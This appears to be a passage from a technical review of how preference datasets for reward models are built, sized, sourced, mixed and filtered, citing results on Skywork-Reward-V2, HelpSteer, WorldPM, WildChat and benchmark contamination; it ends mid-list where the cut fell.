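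Reversing labels added four points by round eight with human guidance and almost nothing without it. This may be because reversal helps only when most of the reversed labels were wrong. Reversing a set with 80% wrong labels makes it as informative as one with 20% wrong labels, but a set that is half wrong carries no information either way. In a later check, people agreed with 92% of the reversals made by the full pipeline. When Liu and colleagues used their 2024 reward model with 8 billion parameters as the filter, people agreed with only 57%. If the mistaken reversals are random noise, a pair reversed by the full pipeline carries about 71% as much information as a clean pair, and one reversed by the older model about 2%.

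In the most quoted result, an 8-billion-parameter reward model beat the best earlier open one, which had 70 billion parameters, after training on about 290,000 pairs, or 1.8% of the 16-million-pair mixture. This figure comes from an early point in a single training run. Nobody built a separate dataset of that size, and the pairs were clean only because the whole pipeline had already run. The result also doesn't show that the other 98% was unnecessary. The older 70B model averages about 73 on the six benchmarks used, while the finished 8B model, trained on the 26 million pairs, averages 86.

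The gains also appeared in policies trained with the reward models. Liu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Llama-3.1-8B with two of their reward models of the same size. The policy's average score on four conversation benchmarks started at 33.2, fell to 31.6 with the 2024 reward model, and rose to 40.9 with the new one.

These results may not generalize well. They come from one team's pipeline, which would take most of a year to repeat. The ablation results are benchmark averages, which can hide losses on particular tasks, and overlap between public training data and test prompts is hard to rule out completely. The annotators also prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those they could not decide. Benchmarks contain mostly clear-cut pairs too, so part of the improvement may come from making the training data more like the tests.

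### The case for small datasets

Before this, the best-known evidence on data quality favoured small sets. Shen and colleagues found that a reward model trained on 10,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF scored higher on the first RewardBench than one trained on 140,000 pairs from HH-RLHF. Adding more pairs from the same dataset often failed to improve the score and sometimes lowered it.

Nvidia's HelpSteer2 took the idea furthest. In the original release (*HelpSteer2*, 2024), annotators rated qualities such as helpfulness and correctness from 0 to 4. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) added direct comparisons in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, collecting and filtering them much as Nvidia later did for HelpSteer3. They also dropped pairs on which the annotators had no overall preference. Agreement (weighted kappa) rose from 0.49 to 0.88, and 7,118 pairs remained.

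Weighting the loss on these pairs by the strength of each preference (1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better") raised a 70-billion-parameter model's RewardBench score from 91.5 to 92.7. Starting from a model already trained on the helpfulness ratings and making one further adjustment raised the score to 94.1, the highest on the leaderboard in October 2024.

Skywork took the same approach with 80,000 pairs filtered from public data, and reward models trained on them also ranked near the top of that leaderboard. Scores collected by Liu and colleagues show that models trained on either dataset have done less well on later benchmarks.

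| Reward model | Training pairs | First RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench, hard pairs | Average of seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | About 7,000, plus ratings | 93.9 | 76.7 | 47.8 | 71.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | About 80,000 | 93.1 | 71.8 | 49.3 | 69.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 26 million | 85.2 | 61.3 | 54.8 | 70.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 26 million | 96.4 | 84.1 | 86.5 | 85.8 |

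On the first RewardBench, reward models trained on 7,000 carefully prepared pairs scored nearly as well as those trained on 26 million. On RM-Bench's hard pairs, where the wrong answer has the more attractive style, the reward models trained on small sets did no better than guessing. A small set may contain too few pairs in which style and quality conflict. The smallest Skywork model has less than a hundredth as many parameters as Nvidia's model but scores nearly as well on average.

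HelpSteer2's results also depended on a strong base model. Liu and colleagues used the same recipe to train reward models on dozens of public datasets. The model trained on HelpSteer2 averaged 63.6, while the one trained on HelpSteer3, which has more than five times as many pairs, averaged 68.2. Small clean datasets are still good value for money, but they no longer produce the best reward models.

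### Fifteen million votes from a forum

In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of dataset size without expensive labelling. They took 15 million pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and treated the answer with more net votes as preferred. They trained reward models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters and tracked the test loss as the data grew.

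| Kind of test | 1.5B | 7B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting planted errors and irrelevant answers | Improved | Improved | Improved |
| Questions with checkable answers | No improvement | Mixed | Improved |
| Preferences of people or GPT-4 | No improvement | No improvement | No improvement |

More votes made the reward models better at finding flaws. They also helped with objective questions, such as maths and code, but only the largest model improved consistently. On harder tests of coding and science, the 7B model's loss rose with more data. For subjective preferences, loss on Chatbot Arena votes, HelpSteer2's expert labels and GPT-4's labels soon levelled off or got worse, whatever the size of the model.

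Wang and colleagues suspect that the reward model and the subjective tests conflict over style. Early in training, the model classified 82% of pairs correctly when the preferred answer was longer and 57% when it was shorter. More data steadily raised accuracy on the pairs with shorter preferred answers and left accuracy on the others about the same, so the model came to depend less on length. If the test labels favour long answers, this change would lower its score. Correcting for style put the 72B model ahead of the 7B one on most of the subjective tests, but more training data still did not help.

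The plateau probably has more to do with whose preferences the data contain than with subjective preferences in general. The fifteen million votes came from programmers and mathematicians, whose opinions can't stand in for those of the people a chatbot will serve. Skywork-Reward-V2 8B scores 77.3 on PPE Preference, which consists of Arena votes, while its 2024 predecessor scores 62.2. In Liu and colleagues' comparison of single datasets, 100,000 votes from the same site gave the best result on that test (69.4) but a poor average across all seven benchmarks.

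### When size pays

A large noisy dataset can still be useful as preparation for a small clean one. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned 72B reward models on three preference datasets, with and without first training them on forum votes. The forum training helped most where careful labels were scarce. With HelpSteer2's 7,000 pairs, it raised accuracy on RM-Bench's coding pairs from 60.8% to 69.3%. With a dataset of 800,000 pairs, it raised accuracy only from 72.2% to 73.5%.

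A larger, noisier dataset helps when its mistakes are random, when the new pairs cover something the old ones lack, and when the labels come from people whose preferences the reward model is supposed to learn. For objective questions, the base model must also be large enough to recognize a right answer. A few thousand carefully checked pairs are worth collecting first, because without them a developer cannot tell whether the mistakes in a larger set are random.

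It also takes little effort to test whether a dataset's size is still improving the reward model. Shen and colleagues recommend comparing a model trained on the full set with one trained on 10% to 25% of it. For curated data, Liu and colleagues suggest stopping when another million pairs adds less than about 0.3 points to the average benchmark score. As an illustration, they assume that a gold label costs 50 cents, a silver one 5 cents and an automatically filtered pair 1 cent. At those prices, $50,000 buys either 100,000 gold labels or a mixture of 50,000 gold labels, 300,000 silver ones and a million filtered pairs. Their results favour the mixture if the gold labels are good enough to guide the rest.

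## Where should the prompts come from, and which subjects should they cover?

Preference labels cover only the requests in the training prompts, however many labels a developer buys. If a dataset has no coding questions, the reward model gets no direct evidence about what makes one program better than another. Its scores for code then depend on what its base model had already learned and on patterns picked up from other subjects, such as scoring longer answers higher.

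Developers take prompts from logs of real conversations, pay people to write them, or reuse instruction datasets, in which language models wrote many of the prompts. The table describes a widely used example of each source.

| | WildChat | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the prompts | Users of a free chatbot | Paid workers, mostly in the US | Language models, researchers and chatbot users |
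| Size | 1 million conversations | About 160,000 comparisons | About 64,000 prompts |
| Languages | Many | English | English |
| Length | Often several turns | About four comparisons per conversation | Mostly a single request |

### Logs of real users

WildChat's creators gave people free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to record their conversations. The logs therefore contain real requests, including vague and misspelled ones. They probably underrepresent people whose employers pay for a chatbot and people unwilling to have private questions recorded. Arena attracts visitors who want to compare models, so its prompts probably include more riddles and trick questions than ordinary use would.

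Logs also go out of date, because people ask for what they think a chatbot can do. WildChat's million conversations end in April 2024. ShareGPT, an older collection of about 90,000 ChatGPT conversations that users chose to share, ends a year earlier. Wang and colleagues suspect that ShareGPT users kept their requests in other languages simple because models were still weak in those languages.

HelpSteer3-Preference sampled prompts from two logs of ChatGPT conversations, WildChat and ShareGPT. It balanced the WildChat prompts by topic and complexity and the ShareGPT prompts by language, and removed potentially unsafe requests. Other models rewrote ChatGPT's earlier replies in each conversation.

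| Subset | Pairs | Source of prompts | Average turns of context | Average characters of context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | WildChat | 3.2 | 2,545 |
| Science and technology | 4,918 | WildChat | 3.6 | 2,588 |
| Code | 8,857 | ShareGPT | 3.7 | 3,343 |
| Multilingual | 8,063 | ShareGPT | 4.0 | 2,110 |

Contexts in HelpSteer2-Preference, the previous version, averaged only 711 characters, and its prompts excluded code and languages other than English. The new code prompts span 14 programming languages, led by Python (38%) and the web languages JavaScript, HTML and CSS (23%). The multilingual prompts span 13 languages, which don't include Arabic or Hindi. Chinese makes up 30% of them, and Korean, French and Spanish about 10% each. These shares follow ShareGPT's.

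A log also contains users' reactions, which could serve as free labels. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi et al., 2026) trained reward models on 186,000 responses from WildChat, using a language model to infer from the user's next message how satisfied they were. But in a sample of 10,000 messages, 82% expressed no opinion of the previous response, 17% were negative and only 1% were positive.

Users also complained when the chatbot correctly refused a request. Peng and colleagues found and corrected 572 labels based on such complaints, about 0.3% of the data. With the correction, their 4-billion-parameter reward model preferred the refusal on 90.4% of RM-Bench's harmful prompts, up from 28.5% without it. But its accuracy on harmless prompts, where it should prefer the helpful answer, fell from 97.0% to 72.0%.

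### Prompts from paid workers

Paying people to write prompts lets a developer ask for whatever the logs lack, but the result depends on the instructions and on who does the work. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected HH-RLHF. Workers chatted with a language model about anything that could be done in text and chose between two responses at each turn. In a separate task, they tried to provoke harmful answers.

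A small group wrote most of the prompts, with about 20 people accounting for roughly 80% of the data early in the project. Bai and colleagues picked regular workers for the sophistication and variety of their conversations, discouraged repetition, and sent them ideas such as rewriting a text in another style or asking questions about a long document. Still, a group that small has a limited range of interests. None of the 28 regular workers who answered a survey was 55 or older.

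HH-RLHF contains almost no code, because the instructions to workers never mentioned programming and most workers probably had little experience with it. Wang and colleagues also criticize the dataset's prompts for being simple and not very diverse, partly because the models of the time could not do much.

These old prompts are still in use. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) describes 150,000 manually labelled examples. Most of their prompts came from open datasets such as HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, and only a small share came from real users. For prompts that already had two responses, newer models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 supplied a third, but the prompts themselves stayed the same.

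### Prompts from models and instruction datasets

UltraFeedback takes its prompts from six sources. UltraChat contains conversations that ChatGPT wrote, and Evol-Instruct contains instructions that a language model made progressively harder. FLAN turns academic language tasks into instructions. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite a false answer, and FalseQA contains questions that rest on a false premise. The sixth source is ShareGPT, so some of the prompts come from real users.

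Having a language model write the prompts is a cheap way to cover many subjects and control how difficult the prompts are. But the model usually writes complete, clearly worded requests, while a real user may paste an error message with no question. A reward model trained only on clear requests gets little training in judging whether a response to an unclear one matches what the user intended.

An English-only set also misses some kinds of error. Wang and colleagues told their multilingual annotators to penalize answers in the wrong language, an error that rarely occurs when every prompt is in English. Reusing an academic dataset such as TruthfulQA is risky too, because developers also use it to test finished models.

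### When PPO uses unfamiliar prompts

PPO trains the policy on a chosen set of prompts, so the reward model has to be reliable on those prompts in particular. Malik and colleagues took the prompts for their PPO runs from the Tulu preference mixture. The policy scored 54.1 before training. The table leaves out three reward models that scored poorly on RewardBench 2 and two that started from a later Tulu checkpoint.

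| Reward model started from | Training pairs | RewardBench 2 | Policy after PPO | Best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu SFT | Tulu (6 models) | 49.8–60.0 | 59.5–60.7 | 48.0–53.6 |
| Tulu SFT | Tulu and Skywork | 67.9 | 60.4 | 53.8 |
| Tulu SFT | Skywork (2 models) | 65.6–66.7 | 57.0–58.5 | 49.2–50.0 |
| Llama Instruct | Tulu | 69.4 | 56.4 | 54.7 |
| Llama Instruct | Tulu and Skywork (2 models) | 71.9–72.9 | 54.5–55.8 | 55.7–56.4 |

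The reward models trained only on Skywork's pairs scored higher on RewardBench 2 than those trained only on Tulu's. But policies trained with the Skywork-only models improved by less than 4 points on average, compared with 6 points for the Tulu-only models. With a mismatched base model, the improvement was even smaller, at about 1.5 points.

Malik and colleagues attribute the Skywork result to the difference in prompts, but the best-of-16 results, which involve no PPO, suggest that this is only part of the explanation. The Llama-based models did best in best-of-16, so their problem is specific to training a policy. The Skywork-only models, however, did worse in best-of-16 than all but one of the Tulu-only models. Reward models may learn less about these tasks from Skywork's pairs, whatever prompts PPO uses.

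The two mixtures also differ in their responses and labels, and Tulu's includes some on-policy responses. Isolating the effect of the prompts would require responses to both sets of prompts from the same models, labeled by the same judge.

Whatever the cause, the problem is fairly easy to remedy. Adding the Tulu pairs to the Skywork ones raised the policy's score to 60.4. Before running PPO, a developer can collect and label responses to a sample of the prompts the policy will train on.

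### Do subjects interfere with one another?

Covering more subjects could make a reward model worse at each of them. Quan (2024) tested this in *DMoERM* by training reward models from Qwen-1.8B-Chat on roleplay, chitchat and text creation, separately and together, and measuring their accuracy on held-out pairs. The dataset was more than 98% Chinese.

| Training data | Roleplay | Chitchat | Text creation |
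|---|---|---|---|
| The tested task only | 56.7% | 54.3% | 58.1% |
| All three tasks | 52.0% | 51.5% | 54.8% |
| One of the other tasks only | 50.8–52.4% | 51.0–51.1% | 49.8–50.3% |

Training one model on all three tasks lowered accuracy by 3 to 5 points compared with training a separate model for each, even though the combined set was larger. On roleplay and chitchat, the combined model lost most of its advantage over chance. But even the separate models were barely better than guessing. The whole dataset had only 21,680 examples, and with 1,000 test pairs per task, the standard error of the difference in accuracy would be about 2 points.

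Quan's solution was to send each prompt to a separate reward model for its type of task. Within each task, additional small models scored individual qualities, such as empathy in roleplay. For roleplay, accuracy was about 56% after training on that task alone and 68% after combining the scores for individual qualities. Scoring the qualities that made a response good seems to have helped more than separating prompts by subject.

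Su, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *RM-OPD*, explain interference through gradients, the directions in which training on each subject would move the model's weights. After one small step on a mixture, the loss on subject e changes by approximately

−η · [ λₑ · ‖gₑ‖² + sum over other subjects d of λ_d · ⟨gₑ, g_d⟩ ],

where η is the step size, λ is a subject's weight in the mixture and g is its gradient. The inner product ⟨gₑ, g_d⟩ is positive when the two subjects pull the weights in similar directions and negative when they conflict. Suppose maths and safety have equal weight and the maths gradient has length 1. An inner product of −0.5 halves the progress on maths, and anything below −1 makes maths worse.

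Su and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter generative reward model, adding one subject after another. The table gives its accuracy on the first RewardBench.

| Training | Safety | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 71.9% | 86.6% | 86.8% |
| Maths added | 68.9% | 96.4% | 91.6% |
| Code added | 68.0% | 94.0% | 93.4% |
| Safety added | 82.2% | 92.6% | 93.8% |

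Adding code and safety data lowered maths accuracy by almost 4 points, but it was still 6 points above its starting point. Code accuracy improved more from the maths data than from the code data. Data from one subject could therefore help or hurt accuracy on another, and the losses were small compared with the gains.

The losses also seem avoidable. Su and colleagues trained a specialist model for each of the three subjects, then trained a single model to imitate all three. That model roughly matched the specialists and sometimes beat them. Its average score on eight benchmarks was about 5% higher, in relative terms, than that of a model trained directly on the mixture. A single 7-billion-parameter model can evidently learn all three skills, and the difficulty lies partly in how it is trained.

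Size appears to help ordinary reward models learn from mixed data. Bai and colleagues mixed HH-RLHF with comparisons of summaries and found that large reward models, with up to 52 billion parameters, did as well on each kind of data as models trained on that kind alone. The result covers only two kinds of task, but it makes it risky to generalize from Quan's 1.8-billion-parameter model.

### What HelpSteer3's subsets show

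Wang and colleagues provide a more recent test with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and the Bradley–Terry loss.

| Training subset | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| General | 77.1 | 69.7 |
| Science and technology | 78.4 | 68.9 |
| Code | 73.5 | 72.0 |
| The three above together | 79.9 | 73.7 |
| Multilingual | 82.4 | 69.4 |
| All four | 78.5 | 68.9 |

Combining the three English subsets gave better results than any of them alone, the opposite of what Quan found. Adding the multilingual subset lowered both scores. However, the multilingual subset alone produced the best result on RM-Bench, which is in English, so a large model can apply what it learns from Chinese or French pairs to English ones. The mixture of languages therefore doesn't obviously explain the drop.

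A more likely cause is that the English and multilingual labels came from different annotation companies, so a model trained on both has to fit two standards with a single score. Datasets on different subjects usually come from different people, so apparent interference between subjects may often come from differences between labellers. Nvidia's generative reward model was less affected. When trained on all four subsets, it scored about the same on RM-Bench as the version trained only on the English ones (82.7 against 82.8) and higher on JudgeBench (75.1 against 73.4).

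### Coding prompts don't always teach coding

A prompt's subject is a poor guide to what a reward model learns from a preference pair. On JudgeBench's coding questions, the reward model trained only on code pairs scored 54.8%, while the one trained on science and technology pairs scored 66.7%. JudgeBench has only 42 coding questions, so the gap is about five questions, but the science and technology model also scored higher on RM-Bench's coding section, by 68.5% to 65.5%. Both benchmarks test only whether a program works, whereas the code labels also reflect comments and style. If two programs are both correct but one has better comments, the model learns about comments from that pair.

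Code prompts seem more useful when the test resembles the annotators' task. Wang and colleagues trained one policy with their English reward model and another with an older Nvidia reward model, whose training data, HelpSteer2, excluded code. They tested both on WildBench, which uses a language model to grade responses to real users' requests. On coding requests, the first policy scored 62.0 and the second 57.6. On the other four kinds of request, their scores differed by at most 1.4 points. But each policy was trained on its own reward model's prompts, so the first policy's advantage in coding may come from that practice as well as from better reward scores.

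*Olmo 3* (2025) reports a similar problem with DPO. Ai2's researchers began with a nearly uniform sample of 100,000 prompts, then tried mixtures that combined 50,000 prompts from that sample with 50,000 from a single subject. Extra prompts from a subject didn't consistently improve results in that subject, because the subject does not determine how the two responses to a prompt differ. This evidence concerns only policies, but the explanation should apply even more strongly to reward models, which learn only from that difference. Developers should therefore check how the responses differ in each subject before adding more prompts from it.

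### Experiments that change only the prompts

Few experiments change the source of the prompts while keeping the generators and judge the same, and no published one appears to do so for an ordinary reward model. The closest is in AIR, where He and colleagues checked their conclusions by repeating a comparison of six labelling methods with prompts from UltraFeedback instead of ShareGPT. Comparing the two runs also shows how the prompts affect the results. The table averages the DPO results over the six methods.

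| Benchmark | ShareGPT prompts | UltraFeedback prompts |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, out of 10 | 6.8 | 6.5 |
| WildBench | 25.7 | 25.9 |
| Eurus (maths, code, reasoning) | 57.8 | 58.6 |
| LiveBench | 24.2 | 23.6 |
| Arena-Hard | 32.0 | 34.0 |
| Average, with MT-Bench out of 100 | 41.6 | 41.4 |

ShareGPT and UltraFeedback prompts gave nearly the same average results, but they did better on different tests. With all six labelling methods, ShareGPT prompts gave better results on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversation, while UltraFeedback prompts gave better results on the Eurus tests. The six comparisons are not independent because they use the same prompts, and UltraFeedback contains ShareGPT prompts, which may hide some of the difference. This limited evidence suggests choosing prompts for the skills a developer needs instead of looking for one best source.

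He and colleagues also separated single-turn from multi-turn prompts. Multi-turn prompts raised second-turn scores on MT-Bench by 0.7 points but had no effect on single-turn tests. Most benchmarks have only single-turn questions, so they would miss much of the benefit of realistic conversations.

In another experiment, they selected prompts by how much an AI judge's scores varied across five models' responses. Prompts with little variation produced better policies, by 3.7 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 4.6 on Arena-Hard. These prompts also did better, by 2.2 points on average, than the prompts two language models had rated clearest and most specific. Copying this rule for a reward model would be unwise. Low variation means that paired responses have similar scores, which makes their labels less reliable. Some of the gains may also have come from the selected prompts having better responses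 for DPO to imitate.

To test how the number of users behind the training data affects reward models, Peng and colleagues built pairs of equal-sized datasets from WildChat, one with ten times as many users as the other. The reward model trained on more users did better on RM-Bench's normal condition at every dataset size they tried. The extra users may have helped by asking more varied questions or, because they also supplied the feedback, by averaging out individual habits of praise and complaint. Both explanations favor sampling a few conversations from each of many users in a log over sampling many from a few.

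## What happens when many open preference datasets are combined?

Few developers can collect prompts on every subject from thousands of users, so most combine datasets that others have published. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2024) describes one such mixture of about 700,000 pairs from eight sources. A combined set covers more prompts and generators than any of its parts, but it also inherits their labelling standards, their mistakes and any test questions they contain.

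### "Better" means something different in each dataset

Skywork's set of 80,000 preference pairs is a good example because it is small and well documented. Its first version had 81,973 pairs from seven datasets, four of them from the Magpie series.

| Source | Pairs | Who wrote the responses | Why one response counts as better |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 7,221 | People and six language models | People rated it more helpful |
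| OffsetBias | 8,504 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus | The other response looks good but contains a specific error |
| WildGuardMix | 6,709 | Eight language models | It refuses a harmful request or answers a harmless one |
| Magpie (four datasets) | 59,539 | Llama 3 and 3.1 models | ArmoRM scored it highest of five |

The original labels use different scales. HelpSteer2 has ratings from 0 to 4, ArmoRM gives decimal scores, and WildGuardMix records only whether a response refuses. Converting them all to "chosen" and "rejected" hides these differences, so a pair rated 4 against 0 counts as much as a pair rated 3 against 2.

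Scores from a single labeller may not be comparable across generators either. ArmoRM often scored responses from the 8-billion-parameter Llama higher than responses from the 70-billion-parameter versions. Liu and colleagues suspected a bias in ArmoRM, so they subtracted 0.1 from every score in the 8B dataset and 0.05 from every score in one of the 70B datasets. These corrections are large, since ArmoRM's average scores in other experiments were around 0.15. Only 42 pairs from the 8B dataset remained after the correction and further filtering.

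*When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compared five open datasets that developers use for DPO: the Tulu mixture, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer, a general mixture called ORPO, and Code-Preference-Pairs. In some of the code pairs, the two programs do the same thing and the chosen one just has more comments. Many HelpSteer pairs contain two responses of nearly equal quality.

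The researchers also scored every response with FsfairX, an older open reward model. On each of the four non-code datasets, its scores agreed with the labels on only 70% to 80% of pairs. FsfairX makes mistakes too, so the share of wrong labels could differ from the 20% to 30% disagreement rate. If it were wrong on 15% of pairs, independently of the labels, 75% agreement would imply that about 14% of the labels were wrong.

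### Why the largest dataset dominates

Plain pooling puts all the pairs together and gives each one equal weight. With n_k pairs from dataset k and n pairs in total, the loss is

pooled loss = sum over datasets k of (n_k / n) · average loss on dataset k,

so each dataset's influence is proportional to its size. This matters most when datasets disagree. Suppose that the longer of two equally correct answers wins 70% of the time in one dataset and 30% of the time in another. If the first dataset supplies 93% of the pairs, the longer answer wins 67% of the time in the pool, and a reward model that can't tell the datasets apart gives it a bonus of 0.72. That is close to the 0.85 it would learn from the first dataset alone. With equal shares, the bonus would be zero.

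Magpie supplied 93% of the 378,000 pairs that Liu and colleagues started with. They worried that it would dilute the other sources, so they cut it by hand. They kept the 30% of Magpie's maths and coding pairs with the highest average ArmoRM scores, and 10% of its pairs from all other subjects combined. Magpie's share fell to 73%, and maths alone now makes up 36% of the whole set. A reward model trained on the other sources already handled WildGuardMix's ordinary safety pairs well, so they kept only its adversarial pairs, in which the prompt tries to trick a model. They say that they did not look for the best correction to the scores and do not claim that their selection method is optimal.

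The alternative of giving each dataset equal weight can also fail. *AutoMixAlign* (Corrado, Katz-Samuels and colleagues, 2025) compared both rules on three combinations of datasets, using only DPO policies. The table gives average benchmark scores.

| Datasets combined | Plain pooling | Equal weight per dataset | Adaptive weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena votes and code | 35.1 | 35.5 | 40.2–41.8 |
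| UltraFeedback and safety | 49.4 | 53.2 | 53.5–53.8 |
| Arena votes, code and safety | 51.0 | 45.0 | 53.2–54.4 |

Equal weights helped in the second combination and hurt in the third, where the score on one coding test fell from 54.9 to 37.8. Corrado and colleagues point out that equal weighting can devote too much training to datasets that are easy to learn.

Their own method first trains a specialist model on each dataset. It then trains one general model on all of them, repeatedly measuring how far its loss on each dataset exceeds the specialist's and giving more weight to datasets with a larger excess. The comparison helps because a high loss alone may only mean that the labels are noisy, in which case the specialist's loss will also be high. The method takes about twice as much computation as ordinary DPO. The same idea could be used for reward models, but these experiments did not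 test that.

### Duplicates and leaked test questions

Open datasets draw heavily on one another. Djuhera and colleagues found that the Tulu mixture overlaps substantially with UltraFeedback, and both UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2 take prompts from ShareGPT. A pair that appears in two datasets counts twice in the pooled loss. If the datasets label it differently, training pushes the two responses' scores together, as it would for a tie.

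A repeated prompt with new responses is less of a problem. If one of the responses also appears in another comparison, it can even improve connectivity by linking the scores in the two comparisons. But developers should keep all the pairs for a given prompt in either the training data or the test data. Otherwise, accuracy on the held-out pairs will be inflated.

Pooling also makes it easier to train on test questions by accident, as happened with Skywork's set. Nathan Lambert, who led the first RewardBench, traced the prompts that overlapped with RewardBench to Magpie-Ultra in an online note, *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)*. Llama 3.1 405B wrote both the prompts and the responses in Magpie-Ultra. Lambert had not expected contamination, because the Magpie method gives a model an empty chat template and lets it make up the user's message. Most likely,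 Llama had seen public test questions during its own training and reproduced them.

The 4,957 pairs that Skywork removed for its second version made up 6% of the original set and 18% of its Magpie-Ultra pairs. The removed pairs matched prompts in RewardBench, which has only 2,985, so some of those prompts must have matched more than one pair.

*Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* recounts that the first version had led the RewardBench leaderboard, but the 8B model's score there did not fall after the removal. On RewardBench 2, which uses different prompts, Malik and colleagues report that the second version scored 1.4 points lower than the first for the 8B model and 0.5 points lower for the 27B model. These small differences could be chance, but they are consistent with the removed pairs having been ordinary, mildly useful training data. The overlap was in the prompts, and a reward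 model that has seen a prompt with other responses still has to judge the new ones.

Developers can't know in advance whether leaked benchmark data will do much damage, so anyone who pools datasets has to compare every source with every benchmark, including sources generated entirely by a language model.

### Two mixtures that worked better together

The best evidence for pooling comes from the RewardBench 2 experiments. Malik and colleagues trained reward models on the Tulu mixture (270,000 pairs), on Skywork's set (80,000 pairs) and on the two combined, using five base models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. The combined data gave the highest average score with every base model. The table shows averages over the five models.

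| RewardBench 2 domain | Tulu | Skywork | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 72.8 | 61.9 | 74.8 |
| Precise instruction following | 36.1 | 37.1 | 41.3 |
| Math | 63.2 | 63.0 | 63.1 |
| Safety | 81.9 | 88.7 | 86.3 |
| Focus | 73.7 | 89.0 | 86.3 |
| Ties | 57.6 | 59.9 | 70.3 |
| Average | 64.2 | 66.6 | 70.3 |

Tulu's pairs were much better for factuality, and Skywork's were better for safety and focus. Skywork's advantages may come from two of its sources. WildGuardMix has examples that train a model when to refuse, and OffsetBias contains well-written but flawed responses, which are close to what the Focus domain tests.

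Although Tulu supplied 77% of the combined pairs, the combination kept about four fifths of the smaller Skywork set's lead over Tulu on focus and two thirds of its lead on safety. This makes sense if the two sets mostly cover different things, because a reward model can fit both when they don't conflict. The size of each set then matters much less than in the example about length.

The comparison has two weaknesses. First, the combined set was larger than either part, so some of the gain may come from having more data. Malik and colleagues found that using only a sample of either set made results worse, but Skywork's set beat another set more than three times its size, so the number of pairs can't be the main factor. Second, each figure comes from the best of several training runs, chosen by RewardBench 2 score, which favors whichever mixture had the most runs.

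The gain also varied a lot by base model. Adding Tulu's pairs to Skywork's raised the average by 1.5 points for Tulu 8B SFT and by 8.8 for Qwen 7B Instruct. Most of Qwen's gain came from the Ties domain, which has only 102 prompts. In the PPO experiments, the combined set trained better policies than Skywork's set alone, so it had some benefit outside the benchmark too.

### When the sources disagree

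Combining preference datasets can go wrong because different datasets can shift a reward model's scores in different directions. Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment*, trained a separate reward model on each of five human-labelled sets: the helpful and harmless halves of HH-RLHF, volunteers' conversations from OpenAssistant, answers from OpenAI's WebGPT, and OpenAI's summaries. On harmlessness test pairs, training on harmlessness data shifted the score gaps between preferred and rejected responses in one direction, and training on any of the other four sets shifted them in another. Even reward models whose gaps shifted the same way differed in the average size and spread of those gaps.

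Because of these differences, averaging the five reward models' scores worked poorly. Zeng and colleagues found that the mean score was only 53% to 58% accurate across the five test sets, depending on the base model. One reason is that a model with larger score gaps influences the mean more, regardless of its accuracy.

Training one reward model on all five sets worked much better. Zeng and colleagues sampled 40,000 pairs from each set, repeating pairs from the small ones, so that the larger sets wouldn't dominate. The table compares this pooled model with a model trained only on the set being tested. Calibration error is averaged over all five sets.

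| Base model | Harmless: own data | Harmless: pooled | WebGPT: own data | WebGPT: pooled | Calibration error: own data | Calibration error: pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 69.1% | 64.6% | 65.7% | 66.0% | 0.036 | 0.054 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 70.8% | 66.7% | 64.9% | 64.5% | 0.034 | 0.046 |
| Llama 2 7B | 74.8% | 72.7% | 67.1% | 72.0% | 0.033 | 0.057 |
| Llama 2 13B | 74.8% | 73.9% | 67.1% | 72.0% | 0.028 | 0.056 |

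Pooling the datasets lowered accuracy on harmlessness by 4.5 points for the smallest model but by less than one point for the largest. For the two larger models, pooling raised accuracy on WebGPT, the smallest of the five datasets, by almost 5 points. This fits the other evidence that larger reward models handle mixed data better, although adding a second company's labels made even the 70-billion-parameter HelpSteer3 model worse.

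Calibration got worse at every size. Zeng and colleagues measured it by sorting test pairs into ten groups according to the reward model's confidence, then comparing the average confidence in each group with the share of pairs the model got right. An error of 0.056 means the two differed by 5.6 percentage points on average. One possible cause is that the datasets contain different amounts of label noise. Score gaps should be smaller where labels are noisier, so a reward model that can't identify which dataset a pair came from will be overconfident on some pairs and underconfident on others.

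Poor calibration doesn't harm best-of-N sampling, which uses only the order of the scores, but it can harm PPO. If the reward model exaggerates the gaps between scores for one kind of prompt, PPO will change the policy too much on those prompts.

Zeng and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by adjusting the weight of each source in every training batch. Their method computes a gradient g_k for each source, using only the last layer of the reward model, and picks the weights λ_k that minimize

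‖ sum over sources k of λ_k · g_k ‖², with the weights non-negative and adding up to 1.

If two sources have perpendicular gradients of length 1 and 3, they get weights of 0.9 and 0.1, so the larger gradient no longer dominates the update. With Llama 2 7B, reweighting reduced calibration error from 0.057 to 0.046 and hardly changed accuracy. A small chat model then wrote four responses to each prompt and was trained on the one that scored highest. GPT-4 preferred the policy trained with the reweighted reward model in 45% of comparisons and the one trained with the plain pooled model in 32%.

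### Filtering the pool

Instead of reweighting whole datasets, Djuhera and colleagues tried to keep only the best pairs from each. Their evidence comes from DPO policies. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct rated the quality and difficulty of every prompt, and FsfairX scored the responses. The researchers removed duplicates and kept pairs that met four conditions:

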